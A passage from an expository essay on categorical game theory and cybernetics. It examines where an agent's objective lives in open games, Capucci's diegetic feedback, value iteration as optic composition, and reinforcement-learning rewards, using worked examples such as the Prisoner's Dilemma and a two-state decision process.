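| (C, C) | 3, 3 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| (C, D) | 0, 5 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| (D, C) | 5, 0 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| (D, D) | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

If two players each maximise their own payoff, the only solution is (D, D), the one row in which neither gains by switching alone. If a single player makes both choices and maximises the sum of the payoffs, the only solution is (C, C), where the sum is 6. Capucci and colleagues use this comparison to show that separating the arena from the player allows the same arena and payoff function to have completely different solutions for different players.

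However, the comparison changes both who makes the choices and what they maximise. In this game, the change in what they maximise accounts for the whole difference. Two separate players who each maximise the sum also accept only (C, C), since either player switching alone would lower the sum from 6 to 5, and they reject (D, D), since either switching alone would raise it from 2 to 5. One player who makes both choices but maximises only the first payoff accepts (D, C).

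Merging players matters more when they need to coordinate. Suppose two friends each get 1 if both go to café A, 2 if both go to café B, and nothing if they miss each other. As separate maximisers they accept either café, because neither gains by being the only one to switch from A to B. A single player who chooses for both accepts only B. Capucci and colleagues make the same point with a pair of game trees. In the first, the first and third players always receive equal rewards but cannot coordinate a change of strategy, and all three players choosing left is an equilibrium. In the second, the first player also makes the third's decision, and choosing left throughout is no longer an equilibrium because the merged player can get more by switching both moves to the right.

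The cooperative result also depends on the payoff values. If a lone defector got 7 instead of 5, the game would still be a Prisoner's Dilemma and separate maximisers would still defect. But the largest sum would be 7, so a player who maximises the sum would have one prisoner defect and the other cooperate.

As the two separate players become more tolerant, they accept cooperation only gradually. With a tolerance of 1, they accept (C, D) and (D, C) as well as (D, D), because cooperating against a defector lowers a player's payoff by only 1. They accept (C, C) only when the tolerance reaches 2, the amount each gives up by not defecting against a cooperator.

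The payoff table is also not quite what a player responds to. Suppose the second prisoner sees the first one's move before choosing. If the second prisoner copies that move, the first gets 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, and a maximiser cooperates. If the second always defects, the first gets 0 or 1 and defects. The table and the first prisoner's selection relation are the same in both cases, but the second prisoner's behaviour is part of the first one's context. The rule that Ghani and colleagues give for composing games one after another handles this automatically, by pulling the payoff function back through the later player. (A second prisoner who maximises wouldn't copy cooperation, since defecting would pay 5 instead of 3. Two maximisers therefore still end at (D, D).)

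The dilemma also shows why the theory needs players who don't maximise. Ghani and colleagues observe that a group of maximisers, taken as a single agent, may not maximise anything sensible. Two prisoners who settle on (D, D), for example, both do worse than they would at (C, C). A theory that builds large games from small ones has to describe such groups, so it can't require argmax everywhere. Preferences, unlike arenas, don't compose freely, which is also why Capucci and colleagues advise modellers to build the whole arena first and assign selection relations to the players last.

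### A player who does not maximise

*Higher-Order Decision Theory* (Hedges, Oliva and colleagues, 2015) describes a diner who always orders the second most expensive wine. In the notation above, Ω is the wine list, K gives the prices, and the selection relation accepts a wine if its price is the second highest. If the list has wines at 20, 30 and 40, the diner orders the one at 30. If the restaurant then cuts the price of the 40 wine to 10, the diner orders the one at 20, although neither that wine nor the one at 30 has changed in price.

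No fixed scoring of the wines and their prices would make a maximiser do this. The first order requires the bottle at 30 to score higher than the bottle at 20, and the second requires the reverse. A costate scores one outcome at a time, so it can't contain this diner's goal, which depends on the whole list. An economist could write a new set of scores for each list and predict the diner's order correctly every time. Hedges and colleagues grant this but reply that such a model gives a different causal account of the behaviour. The diner may be following a habit.

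Another of their players is less clear-cut. *Higher-Order Game Theory* (Hedges, Oliva and colleagues, 2015) has three judges choose between contestants A and B by majority vote, in the manner of Keynes's beauty contest. One kind of judge only wants to have voted for the winner. For this judge, K sends each possible vote to the contestant who would then win, and the selection relation accepts a vote x when K(x) = x. If the other two judges split, this judge's vote decides the winner, so either vote is acceptable. If the others both vote for A, then A wins regardless and only a vote for A is acceptable, even though a payoff that depends only on who wins would be the same for both votes.

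An economist could avoid this by listing all eight combinations of votes and assigning payoffs by hand. Hedges and colleagues object that the economist would then do the judge's reasoning by working out who wins in each case, leaving the judge only to choose between 1 and 0. The list would also grow quickly with the number of judges, whereas the rule K(x) = x would stay the same.

This objection applies to the list but not to payoffs in general. The arena could report the judge's own vote along with the winner, and the payoff function could return 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. That function also stays the same for any number of judges, and a player who maximises it makes the same choices as the judge. This holds even when no vote can match the winner, as can happen when the contestant with fewer votes wins. Every vote then scores 0, so the maximiser accepts them all, and Hedges and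 colleagues stipulate that their judge does too. So this judge's goal fits equally well in the payoff function and in the player, but the diner's fits only in the player.

### What a player cannot see

As with the heater's weather, what a player sees can be correlated with the payoff from a choice, and a separate state and costate lose that correlation. *Bayesian open games* works through an example with two coins. Both are biased towards the same side, which comes up 75% of the time and is equally likely to be heads or tails. The player flips one coin and looks at it. Somebody flips the other in secret, and the player gets 1 for predicting it correctly and 0 otherwise. Two heads and two tails each have probability 5/16, and each mixed result has probability 3/16. If the player sees heads, the secret coin therefore shows heads with probability 5/8. A player who maximises the expected payoff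 predicts the side they saw.

If the state and costate were separate, the player would know only that each coin shows heads half the time, so every prediction would look equally good. The player would still want to maximise the payoff, and a correct prediction would still have a payoff of 1, but neither fact would help the player choose a prediction.

Losing such links also makes the mathematics inconsistent. Suppose three people play side by side. The second and third see the same toss of a fair coin and announce the result, and the first gets 1 for correctly betting whether the announcements will agree. With separate states and costates, the value of the bet depends on how the modeller groups the players. If the second and third form a group, their observations stay linked and a bet on agreement is worth 1. If the first and second form a group, the calculation treats the third player's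 observation as independent of the second's, and the same bet is worth 1/2. Grouping should not change the value of a bet, so this rules out the simpler definition of a context.

The context with a shared residual, spelled out for a Bayesian open game, has three parts:

- a set Θ of hidden facts, which is the residual
- a joint probability distribution on Θ × X, which links the hidden facts to what the player observes
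- a payoff function from Θ × Y to probability distributions over R

In the coin example, Θ records the secret coin. After any observation with non-zero probability, a Bayesian player uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of the hidden facts, then picks a move with the highest expected payoff. The selection relation now covers how the player handles information as well as what the player wants.

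Since the probabilities are part of the context, this player's beliefs come from outside, just as the payoffs do. The same distribution describes how the coins behave and what the player believes about them, so the player can't start with a false belief. Modelling someone who wrongly thinks the coins are independent would require changing the selection relation. The format allows this, as long as a selection function can express the new rule. *Bayesian open games* mentions regret minimisation and prospect theory, a psychological model of how people weigh gains, losses and risks, as possible replacements for maximising.

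### Who decides what counts as the goal

The goal in these games therefore lies partly in the payoff function and partly in how the player responds to payoffs. The modeller supplies both, and changing either can change the result. The modeller also decides which choices belong to which player and how payoffs in R become rewards in ℧. Capucci and colleagues leave open what it means mathematically to assign argmax uniformly to every player, so even this standard selection relation comes from game theory and not from the structure of the arena.

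Capucci and colleagues defend separating a decision and its payoff from the player's wish to maximise that payoff on the grounds that this “aligns with classical game theory”. A textbook game is also a list of players, moves and payoffs, to which the theorist adds an assumption about how people play. This is a good answer if the complaint is that categorical games are unusually arbitrary about goals. It doesn't support the stronger claim that categorical games explain goals, because classical games don't explain why players prefer some outcomes to others either.

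The match with classical theory is also less close than the defence implies. Ghani and colleagues note that classical game theory defines utility as the number that players maximise. On that definition the payoff function contains the whole goal, and argmax adds nothing to it. A classical theorist would say that the player who maximised the sum had different utilities from the two prisoners, and was therefore playing a different game. It makes sense to say that the payoffs were the same and only the goals differed if the payoffs are something like money or years of freedom, which people can value differently. Open games allow this reading, since they don't require outcomes to be utilities.

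The main argument for giving the player a separate part is that some players, like the diner, make choices that no fixed scoring of individual outcomes can reproduce. Even then, the selection relation only specifies which choices the diner would accept. It doesn't describe how the diner reads the wine list, compares prices and settles on a bottle, so one can object that these games contain no agents at all.

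## Can the agent's weighing of alternatives be brought inside the system?

Capucci (2023), who helped build categorical games, complains in *Diegetic Representation of Feedback in Open Games* (first posted in 2022) that open games with agency, the version with an arena and selection relations, “have no agents!” The complaint relies on the programme's own definition. In the founding paper, Capucci and colleagues had agents act on an arena through a reparametrisation, a further lens on the parameter port. A neural network's optimiser is such a lens, but a selection relation is only a rule about a set of strategies. The analyst applies it from outside, after closing the arena and working out what each strategy would bring.

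The heater has the same gap. One run at setting 2 returns a single number, −2, to the dial, and the person there can't tell from it whether setting 1 would have been better. They could tell from the heater's table, but its last column lists the results of four separate runs, and no part of the model gathers those results.

Capucci's terms for this come from the study of narrative. Dialogue in a film is diegetic because it happens within the story, while a narrator's voice-over is extra-diegetic because it comes from outside. In an open game with agency, the moves and payoffs are diegetic because they are part of the system, but the comparison of alternatives is extra-diegetic because it happens outside the system.

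### Sending back a whole payoff function

Capucci's repair first changes the feedback that is passed backward. In the older games, the feedback on an outcome in Y was usually a single payoff from a set V, for example a number if there is one player or a pair of numbers if there are two. In Capucci's version, the feedback is a function from Y to V that gives the payoff for every possible outcome, including the ones that didn't happen. The set of all such functions is written V^Y.

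The backward pass then follows from the forward pass. If a step of the game is a function f: X → Y, its backward function turns a payoff function u on Y into a payoff function on X:

x ↦ u(f(x))

Mathematicians call this precomposition, because f runs before u. At setting 2 the heater turns x degrees into x + 8, so the comfort score −|y − 20| becomes −|x − 12|, which scores every possible starting temperature. The system's own backward pass now pulls costates back, which the modeller did earlier, through a system like this, to work out a component's context.

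A step that involves a choice has two inputs, a strategy ω and a situation x. If their current values are ω̄ and x̄, the backward pass returns two functions:

- to the player: ω ↦ u(play(ω, x̄))
- to whatever came before: x ↦ u(play(ω̄, x))

With the room at 12 degrees, a single run gives the person at the dial the values −8, −4, 0 and −4 for settings 0 to 3. These are the comfort scores without the fuel charge. The charge was previously part of the heater's backward function, but it can't be included when that function follows automatically from the forward one. The modeller has to make fuel part of the outcome and let the payoff function subtract the charge, after which a run returns −8, −5, −2 and −7. This moves part of the objective from the middle of the system to its edge. In a talk with the same title as the paper, *Diegetic representation of feedback in open games*, Capucci (2022)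 used a more general version in which the modeller still supplies a backward function, so the charge could have stayed there.

Using the same V everywhere is a simplification. It lets every player see everybody's payoffs, which Capucci calls dangerous, and it makes games with different numbers of players hard to join. He mentions a better version without this restriction but doesn't develop it.

### Holding the other player still

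A payoff function for two players takes a pair of strategies, but each player controls only one of them. Capucci calls the map that splits the function the Nashator. Given current strategies x̄ and ȳ, it returns

n(x̄, ȳ, u) = (x ↦ u(x, ȳ), y ↦ u(x̄, y))

The Topos Institute's *A dynamic monoidal category for strategic games* (2022) describes this as picking out a row and a column of a payoff table. The heater's two functions came from applying the same operation to a setting and a starting temperature.

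Suppose both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma currently defect. The first player's function covers (C, D) and (D, D), and the second player's covers (D, C) and (D, D). The Nashator removes the information that would make a joint change attractive, because neither function includes (C, C), where each player would get 3 instead of 1.

Whether two moves belong to one player or two therefore depends on whether the modeller applies the construction before or after composing them. Applying it to each move separately gives two players, who can each consider only their own deviations. Composing the moves first gives one player, whose feedback covers every pair of strategies. If someone moves first and third in a game, the modeller needs to compose those moves first, or the model splits that person into two players who can't coordinate. Capucci observes that the Nashator can always break up a coalition,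 but that no standard map forms one, because the members must first agree on how to share their payoffs. When the two prisoners became a single player, maximising the sum of their payoffs was one such agreement.

### Turning payoffs into proposals

The player enters the system as a selection lens on the parameter port. Its forward function passes the current strategy to the arena. Its backward function takes the current strategy and the payoff function, and returns the set of strategies the player would accept. A maximiser returns the strategies with the highest payoff, and the diner from the previous section returns the second most expensive wine. The lens contains nearly the same information as a selection relation, but it is now in the position an optimiser has in a learner.

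The backward function also receives the current strategy, so a player's preferences can depend on that strategy. Capucci suggests that an element of Ω could describe a player's attitude to risk as well as their planned moves, as in John Harsanyi's theory of games with incomplete information.

To build a whole game, the modeller puts the players' selection lenses side by side, splits the payoff function with the Nashator, and combines the players' answers into a set of strategy profiles. These three operations replace the Nash product of Capucci and colleagues. Closing the game gives a map G, which sends each profile to the profiles that the players would accept in response. In a normal-form game, each player picks a strategy without seeing the others' choices. If every player in such a game maximises their own payoff, then by Capucci's Theorem 2.8 a profile ω̄ is a Nash equilibrium exactly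 when it is a fixed point of G, meaning ω̄ ∈ G(ω̄).

The next table shows this check for the Prisoner's Dilemma. The middle columns list what each player would get from C and from D if the other player's move stayed the same.

| Current choices | First player: C, D | Second player: C, D | Accepted in response |
|---|---|---|---|
| (C, C) | 3, 5 | 3, 5 | (D, D) |
| (C, D) | 0, 1 | 3, 5 | (D, D) |
| (D, C) | 3, 5 | 0, 1 | (D, D) |
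| (D, D) | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | (D, D) |

Only (D, D) appears in its own row's last column, so it is the only equilibrium.

The theorem's proof is short. Following ω̄ around the diagram produces the best responses to ω̄, and a Nash equilibrium is by definition a best response to itself. The original open games of Ghani and colleagues already had a best-response function, which the modeller supplied for each basic decision. Capucci obtains one by composing lenses, which is tidier but gives the same equilibria.

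G also describes players who are not in equilibrium, but it doesn't guarantee that they will reach equilibrium. If the two friends who want to meet at café A or café B are at different cafés, each wants to go where the other is, so G sends (A, B) to (B, A) and (B, A) back to (A, B). Friends who started apart and always followed G would never meet, even though (A, A) and (B, B) are fixed points. So a fixed point isn't enough to establish goal-directedness. The modeller must also specify how players pick one strategy when G gives several. Capucci compares this choice to the step in gradient descent that turns a direction into new weights.

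The Topos Institute's version specifies the updates more fully. After every round, each player replaces their distribution over strategies with one that weights each strategy in proportion to the value it would have had. If value is payoff, a prisoner facing a cooperator next cooperates with probability 3/8 and defects with probability 5/8, while a prisoner facing a defector next defects with probability 1. Mutual defection is therefore still a fixed point, even though these players don't maximise.

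In games with successive moves, fixed points can depend on threats that nobody tests. Suppose a firm is deciding whether to enter a market, and the existing seller plans a price war if it does. Staying out gives the firm 0 and the seller 2, peaceful entry gives each of them 1, and a price war gives each of them −1. Staying out is the firm's best reply to the plan, and the plan doesn't reduce the seller's payoff while the firm stays out, so neither player would switch. In his talk, Capucci describes the backward flow of feedback as backward induction. Game theorists usually use that term more strictly, to mean that the last player chooses the best move at every position, which would rule out the price war.

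### Payoffs or gains

The costate at the right edge now has to return a function instead of a single payoff. Capucci gives two ways to build one from an ordinary payoff function u. The constant costate returns u whatever the outcome. The other, which he calls Δu, takes the current outcome z̄ and returns the gain or loss from having each other outcome instead:

z ↦ u(z) − u(z̄)

At (C, C), the constant costate gives the first prisoner 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting, while Δu gives 0 and 2. At (D, D), the constant costate gives 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, while Δu gives −1 and 0. Capucci identifies Δu with what game theorists call regret, and prefers it because it resembles the derivative of a loss. Like that derivative, Δu doesn't change when a constant is added to every payoff.

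A maximiser makes the same choice with either costate, but some players don't. For example, suppose two prisoners accept any option worth at least 3. With the constant costate, each finds both options acceptable at (C, C), so mutual cooperation is a fixed point. With Δu, the options are worth 0 and 2, so neither is acceptable. A player who receives the payoffs 3 and 5 and knows they are cooperating can work out the gains, but can't recover the payoffs from the gains alone. Δu also requires payoffs that can be subtracted, so unlike the constant costate, it doesn't work for prizes that aren't numbers.

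### The same design in a learner

Capucci modelled the repair on gradient-based learning. In his talk, he rejects drawing a learner as a system that takes in weights and returns a loss, because a learner needs to know how the loss would change if the weights were slightly different. That information is a covector, a linear function that maps each direction of movement to the rate at which the loss changes. It corresponds to a payoff function over strategies, except that it covers only small changes around the current weights.

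| | Game | Gradient-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent controls | Strategies | Weights |
| Possible changes | Other strategies | Directions of movement |
| Feedback | Payoff function | Covector |
| Backward pass | Precomposition | Reverse derivative |
| Agent's response | Selection function | Raising indices |

In geometry, raising indices means turning a covector into a direction of movement. This usually requires a metric, a rule for measuring the length of a move, and it yields the direction of steepest increase per unit of length. To reduce a loss, the learner moves the opposite way. Suppose a quantity increases by 3 per unit of the first weight and by 4 per unit of the second. With ordinary lengths, the steepest direction is (3, 4). If a unit change in the second weight counts as length 2, it is (3, 1). The metric therefore helps determine what the learner does, as a selection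 function helps determine what a player does, and the modeller supplies both.

The correspondence isn't exact, because raising indices turns a function on directions into a single direction, while a selection function turns a function on strategies into a set of strategies. Capucci acknowledges the mismatch and sketches a possible explanation.

How feedback splits between components also differs. A covector on two weights splits into one covector for each weight without losing anything, because the effect of changing both is the sum of the separate effects. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the effects don't add up this way. Starting from (D, D), the first player loses 1 by switching alone and gains 4 if only the other switches, which sums to a gain of 3, but gains only 2 if both switch. Capucci traces much of the complexity of games to payoff functions that don't split cleanly. He also points to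 competitive gradient descent, which Florian Schäfer and Anima Anandkumar introduced in 2019, as a method that splits gradient feedback differently and makes learners behave like competitors.

### What stays at the edge

The comparison of alternatives and the choice of new strategies are now lenses in the diagram. These games have agents by the founding paper's definition. But the payoff function u is still attached at the right edge, and the modeller still chooses argmax or some other selection function. In the Topos Institute's version, each player also has a function that converts payoffs into values, which puts part of the ranking inside the player. The modeller also supplies that function, though, and updates never change it.

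The costate now supplies more than it did before, because it also returns payoffs for outcomes that never happen. The arena's backward pass calculates what each strategy would bring, so a maximising player only has to pick the largest number. Hedges and colleagues objected to economists who do a judge's reasoning in advance, and the arena similarly calculates the player's options in advance. This works if the players know the rules and each other's strategies, but a person who had to learn by trial and error what the dial does would need a different model.

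Capucci considers whether u and the initial situation should be part of the arena, and advises adding them only when the modeller is ready to analyse the game. He compares an arena without them to a normal form, which lists the players and their strategies, and an arena with them to a normal-form game, which adds utilities. Adding them closes the arena, so it can no longer be joined to other games. If the comfort score were built into the heater, for example, no ventilator could follow it. This is a good reason to attach u last, but it has no bearing on whether an agent's goal lies outside the agent, because it would apply equally to a goal that the modeller thought of as internal.

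### What happened to the follow-up work

Capucci's paper announced three sequels. One would give a general theory of cybernetic systems and their behaviour, with Nash equilibria as a special case. Another would cover the game theory itself, including Bayesian games and learning, and the third would develop a theory of backpropagation for both games and learners.

Only the first seems to have made much progress. In the December talk *From categorical systems theory to categorical cybernetics*, Capucci (2022) described equilibria as maps from a trivial, unchanging system into a game. This would bring the test for equilibrium into the theory as well, but he listed the rules for combining the equilibria of smaller games as work still to do. Capucci and Myers (2023), in *Constructing triple categories of cybernetic processes*, gave a more general setting for the same idea, with Δu still attached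 at the edge. Capucci and Myers (2024), in *Contextful Arrows via Wreath Products*, then published a general theory of how to construct parametrised maps, but it isn't about equilibria. In March 2026 the online encyclopedia nLab still listed the 2023 work only as slides and a video. The other two sequels don't appear to have come out, and by late 2025 Capucci's homepage listed categorical game theory as dormant research.

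Other researchers have kept the older arrangement. Ghani's 2025 work on approximation still defines open games with a separate test for equilibrium. The CyberCat Institute's *From Equilibrium Checking to Learning with the Open Game Engine* (2025) describes its software as fundamentally an equilibrium checker. In the theory, the parameter port returns true or false for each strategy profile. In the software, it returns a record that includes the move, the best available move, and the payoff of each. For a pilot project on airline pricing, the developers replaced this record with a single number and connected an optimiser that adjusts the pricing policy to increase that number. They run the optimiser outside the open-games framework to make it faster.

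## Where does the objective go when an agent acts over many steps?

The games and learners so far run forward once and pass feedback back once. An investor or a robot acts repeatedly, and each action changes the situation it faces next. The standard model for this is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how each action changes the state, and a reward for each action in each state. A policy assigns an action to every state. The agent looks for a policy that maximizes the long-run total of discounted rewards, where each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. An objective can enter as a reward at every step or as a score for the final state.

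### One step as a lens

Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto (2022), in *Value Iteration is Optic Composition*, start from the value function, which estimates the discounted total of rewards from each state onwards. It is a function V from the set of states X to the real numbers ℝ, so it is a costate of (X, ℝ). One step of the decision process is a lens from (X × Act, ℝ) to (X, ℝ), where Act is the set of actions:

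- forward: (x, a) ↦ next(x, a)
- backward: (x, a, r) ↦ reward(x, a) + γr

Here r is the worth of everything that happens after this step. The backward function discounts it and adds the step's own reward. A policy π becomes a second lens, which sends x forward to (x, π(x)) and passes feedback back unchanged. Composing the policy, the step and V gives a new costate:

V′(x) = reward(x, π(x)) + γV(next(x, π(x)))

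This is the Bellman update, the central calculation of dynamic programming, a family of methods for planning many steps ahead. It is the same formula that pulled the comfort score back through the heater. Here it is applied to a system that can be composed with itself, because its left and right boundaries match once the policy is in place.

Unlike a payoff function, this costate changes. The modeller supplies only the first value function, and each update replaces the current one with another.

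### Two states and a discount of 0.9

Suppose an agent in state A can stay there for a reward of 1 or move to state B for a reward of 0. Once in B, it can't leave and receives a reward of 2 at every step. The discount factor is 0.9. The next table starts from the zero costate, so rewards after the last step don't count.

| Steps left | Worth of staying in A now | Worth of moving now | Best action | Value of A | Value of B |
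|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Stay | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.8 | Stay | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 2.71 | 3.42 | Move | 3.42 | 5.42 |
| 4 | 4.08 | 4.88 | Move | 4.88 | 6.88 |
| No limit | 17.2 | 18 | Move | 18 | 20 |

With one or two steps left, the agent has too little time to make up for what it loses by moving. With three or more steps left, moving is better, and the values converge to 18 and 20 as the number of steps grows.

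If the costate instead gives A a final score of 100 and B a score of 0, then with one step left, staying is worth 1 + 90 = 91 and moving is worth 0. Staying remains the best choice with up to 24 steps left. With 25 or more, the agent moves, since at 25 steps moving is worth 16.56 and staying 16.46. The values again converge to 18 and 20.

The reason is clear if we compose the steps before attaching any costate. Staying in A three times gives the backward function r ↦ 2.71 + 0.729r, and moving at once gives r ↦ 3.42 + 0.729r, where r is the score of the agent's final state. The constant contains all the rewards, and the edge costate enters only through r, which is multiplied by 0.9³. A final score of 100 therefore adds 72.9 over three steps, but only about 7.2 over 25.

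Over a short horizon, the edge costate can set the goal. In the savings problem, one of Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto's examples, a person gets utility only from spending. With one step left and a zero costate, they should empty the account. Someone who wants to leave money to their children needs a costate that assigns value to the final balance. Over an infinite discounted horizon, the backward function of the step sets the goal instead. The whole objective then sits away from the edge, whereas in the heater example only a small part of it, the fuel charge, did. If the reward at B were 1 instead of 2, moving would be worth 9 and staying for ever 10, so the agent would stay whatever the starting costate.

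The discount factor is in the same backward function as the reward, and it can also change which action is best. With the original rewards and a discount of 0.4, staying for ever is worth 1.67 and moving is worth 1.33. An impatient agent and a patient one would therefore settle in different states, even though they receive the same reward for each action.

In another example from 2022, the goal comes from the reward, though the starting costate is easy to mistake for it. An agent on a four-by-four grid gets a reward of 1 in the top-left corner. The calculation starts from a value function that already gives the corner 1 and every other cell 0. The corner's value stays at 1 throughout, which only makes sense if the run ends there. In that case, starting from zero everywhere would produce the same function after one update, so the starting costate only saves a step.

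### What composition leaves out

Each row of the table compares two actions. Composing lenses doesn't make this comparison, because the composite with V evaluates one policy at a time. If the policy is always to stay, repeated composition converges to 10 for A. This value is correct for that policy, but the policy is a bad one.

Policy improvement is a separate operation that switches to a better policy by picking the action with the largest reward(x, a) + γV(next(x, a)) in each state. Value iteration alternates the two operations. It builds a chain of lenses in which each policy is the best one for the costate to its right, so in the table the policy is to stay in the last two steps and to move in all earlier steps.

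Rodríguez Sakamoto proves that no optic performs policy improvement. In the deterministic case, this is because a lens sends each state forward to one next state and receives the value of V only at that next state, while an agent choosing between staying and moving needs V at both A and B. The maximisation therefore happens outside the composition, as it did in a closed game, where a selection relation evaluated the strategies.

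### When the edge stops mattering

The starting costate loses its influence because the Bellman update is a contraction. If two value functions differ by at most d in every state, after one update they differ by at most γd. In the example, the two starting costates differ by 100, and 44 updates bring the difference below 1. In *Reinforcement Learning in Categorical Cybernetics*, Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto (2024) give finitely many states and a discount factor strictly between 0 and 1 as the conditions for a fixed policy. The same holds when the agent maximises at every step, so the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lets value iteration start from any function.

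The result can fail without discounting. *Compositional Value Iteration with Pareto Caching* (2024) computes the maximum probability that a system reaches a target, which involves no discount. The correct answer is the smallest solution of the Bellman equation, so the calculation has to start from zero. If a non-target state leads only back to itself, its equation is V(x) = V(x), so a starting guess of 1 never changes, although the true probability is 0.

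With infinitely many states, repeatedly updating a costate may not lead to the true values, even with a discount. Rodríguez Sakamoto requires bounded rewards so that the infinite sum exists, but the costate must also not grow too fast. Suppose the states are the whole numbers, and each step goes from n to n + 1 with zero reward and a discount of 0.9. Every state then has value 0, but a starting costate of (1/0.9)ⁿ stays the same after every update because its growth exactly cancels the discount.

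Many real tasks end, so their objective can include a cost for the final state. Rodríguez Sakamoto includes one, along with a cost for each step, in the linear quadratic regulator, a standard controller for linear systems with quadratic costs. If a rocket has to be at a certain place at a certain time, a good part of the objective is at the edge, in the cost for the final state.

The categorical account doesn't yet include a proof that iteration is a contraction. Composition produces the factor γⁿ, but proving that iteration has a unique limit also requires a notion of distance between value functions. In 2022 Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto did not know whether categories of optics could be given a suitable distance, and in 2024 they left the details to future work. It therefore still takes a classical argument to show that, in the limit, the value supplied at the edge stops mattering and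 the rewards in each step determine the result.

### Agents that don't know the rules

Dynamic programming assumes that the agent knows the rewards and the effects of its actions. In reinforcement learning, the agent must find these out by acting, so the model needs an environment that responds to actions, stores state and starts the next round. The Institute for Categorical Cybernetics says that almost every application beyond game theory needs iteration, and that its researchers had long handled iteration “only semi-formally”.

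Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto's solution is the iteration context. For a lens from (X,S) to (Y,R), in sets, it consists of two sets M and M′, which hold what the surroundings remember, and three pieces of data:

- start: an element of M × X
- respond: a function M × Y → M′ × R
- renew: a function M′ × S → M × X

The renew function, which an ordinary context lacks, turns the end of one round into the beginning of the next.

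For the two-state agent, X is the set of states and Y the set of actions. R consists of pairs of a next state and a reward, and S is trivial. If the agent is in A and moves, the respond function records B as the current state and returns the pair (B, 0). The renew function then presents B to the agent, and the next round begins. When actions have no effect on later rounds, as with a row of slot machines, the environment needs no memory and reduces to a function from actions to feedback, which is an ordinary costate.

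In dynamic programming, the reward was inside the step because the step included the environment. Here the system is only the agent, and the reward arrives at its right edge once per round. The value function, which was a costate at the edge, is now a table inside the agent, in a further lens that Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto call the model. The model's forward function turns the table into a policy, for instance by choosing the action with the highest entry, so the diagram now includes the maximising. Its backward function turns experience into updates to the table.

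Q-learning, a standard method, splits the old backward function, leaving the reward in the environment and the discount in the agent. Suppose the agent moves from A to B, receives a reward of 0, and currently estimates that B is worth 10. It then adjusts its estimate for that move closer to 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. The environment supplies the 0, and the agent multiplies by the discount of 0.9. Since a discount of 0.4 would make staying the better policy, the environment's rewards don't fully determine what this agent aims at. Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto list the reward among the agent's core components but define it a few lines later as the environment's immediate response, so their wording doesn't settle which side it belongs to.

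### Outside the agent, inside the animal

Putting the reward outside the agent follows a convention from the field's main textbook. Sutton and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, place the computation of reward in the environment “because the agent cannot change it arbitrarily”. The boundary marks the limit of control, and it has nothing to do with skin or casing, or with what the agent knows. As the notes *Finite Markov Decision Processes* explain the rule, an agent may know exactly how its rewards arise and still face a hard problem, just as a person can know how a Rubik's cube works and be unable to solve it. The reward has to be out of reach because it defines the task. (Some agents can affect their own reward all the same, which is a problem for a later section.)

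An iteration context respects this rule because the agent's policy changes the inputs to the respond function but never the function itself, but I can't see that this gives a further reason for the rule. Category theory evidently doesn't force one placement of the objective. Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto chose to include rewards in the feedback, though the definition would equally allow an environment that returns only the next state and leaves the agent's own backward function to work out the reward. In *Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence*, de los Riscos, Corbacho and Arbib (2026) call the earlier work an important step but put fixed-point equations and optimality principles in a separate layer of constraints on any implementation.

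Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, accept the formal boundary but call the usual picture of it seriously misleading for animals, because an animal's reward signals come from inside it, for example from its dopamine system. The paper therefore divides the environment into an internal part, which generates the rewards, and an external part, which generates none. The organism contains both the internal environment and the learning agent. The reward is still external to the agent, but only because "agent" now means a part of the animal.

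This raises the question of how the internal part came to reward what it does. Their answer is that an outer measure of fitness selects the inner reward. They fix a learning agent, a set of candidate reward functions and a distribution of environments. With each candidate, the agent produces a lifetime of behaviour, which the fitness function scores. The optimal reward function is the one with the highest expected fitness.

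In one experiment the agent lived for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid, with food in one corner and water in another. The locations varied between lifetimes. Fitness rose by one for every step on which the agent was not hungry, and water contributed nothing directly, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which depended only on hunger and thirst. This was the best:

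| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent thus loses an extra 0.04 if it is also thirsty, although the fitness measure doesn't include thirst. Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one had a penalty of this kind, and only a narrow range of penalties helped. When the penalty was too large, agents were thirsty less often but also ate less. Singh and colleagues hypothesize that the reward captures what holds in every environment, such as the need to drink, while the agent learns what varies, such as where the water is. The penalty compensates for the learner's limits, so an agent that could already plan perfectly for fitness would gain nothing from it.

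*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) describes how later researchers replaced exhaustive search with gradient ascent on the outer return. In one case, the resulting rewards also worked for other kinds of agents and in environments with changed dynamics.

Categorical cybernetics can represent this arrangement, although Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto don't do so in either paper. The reward function would be the parameter of an outer system, a whole lifetime would be its forward pass, and fitness would be the costate. The objective would be back at the edge at the outer level, because fitness scores a finished life. A diagram would make it clear that the inner reward is a result of the model and fitness is an assumption. But the modellers didn't need lenses to find the thirst penalty. It came out of the search instead of being put in by hand, which is what one would want from an explanation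 of a goal.

The explanation also doesn't account for the fitness function, which Singh and colleagues chose themselves. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that a formal account of goals would need a formal account of the evolution that produces them. Such an account is harder to give than a fitness function, because an animal's fitness depends on what other animals do. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that when agents evolve together, their rewards keep changing and have no clear fixed point to converge to, whereas the two-state agent reached the same values from any starting costate because its rewards did not change.

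## Can a goal be carried as a prediction or as a logical condition?

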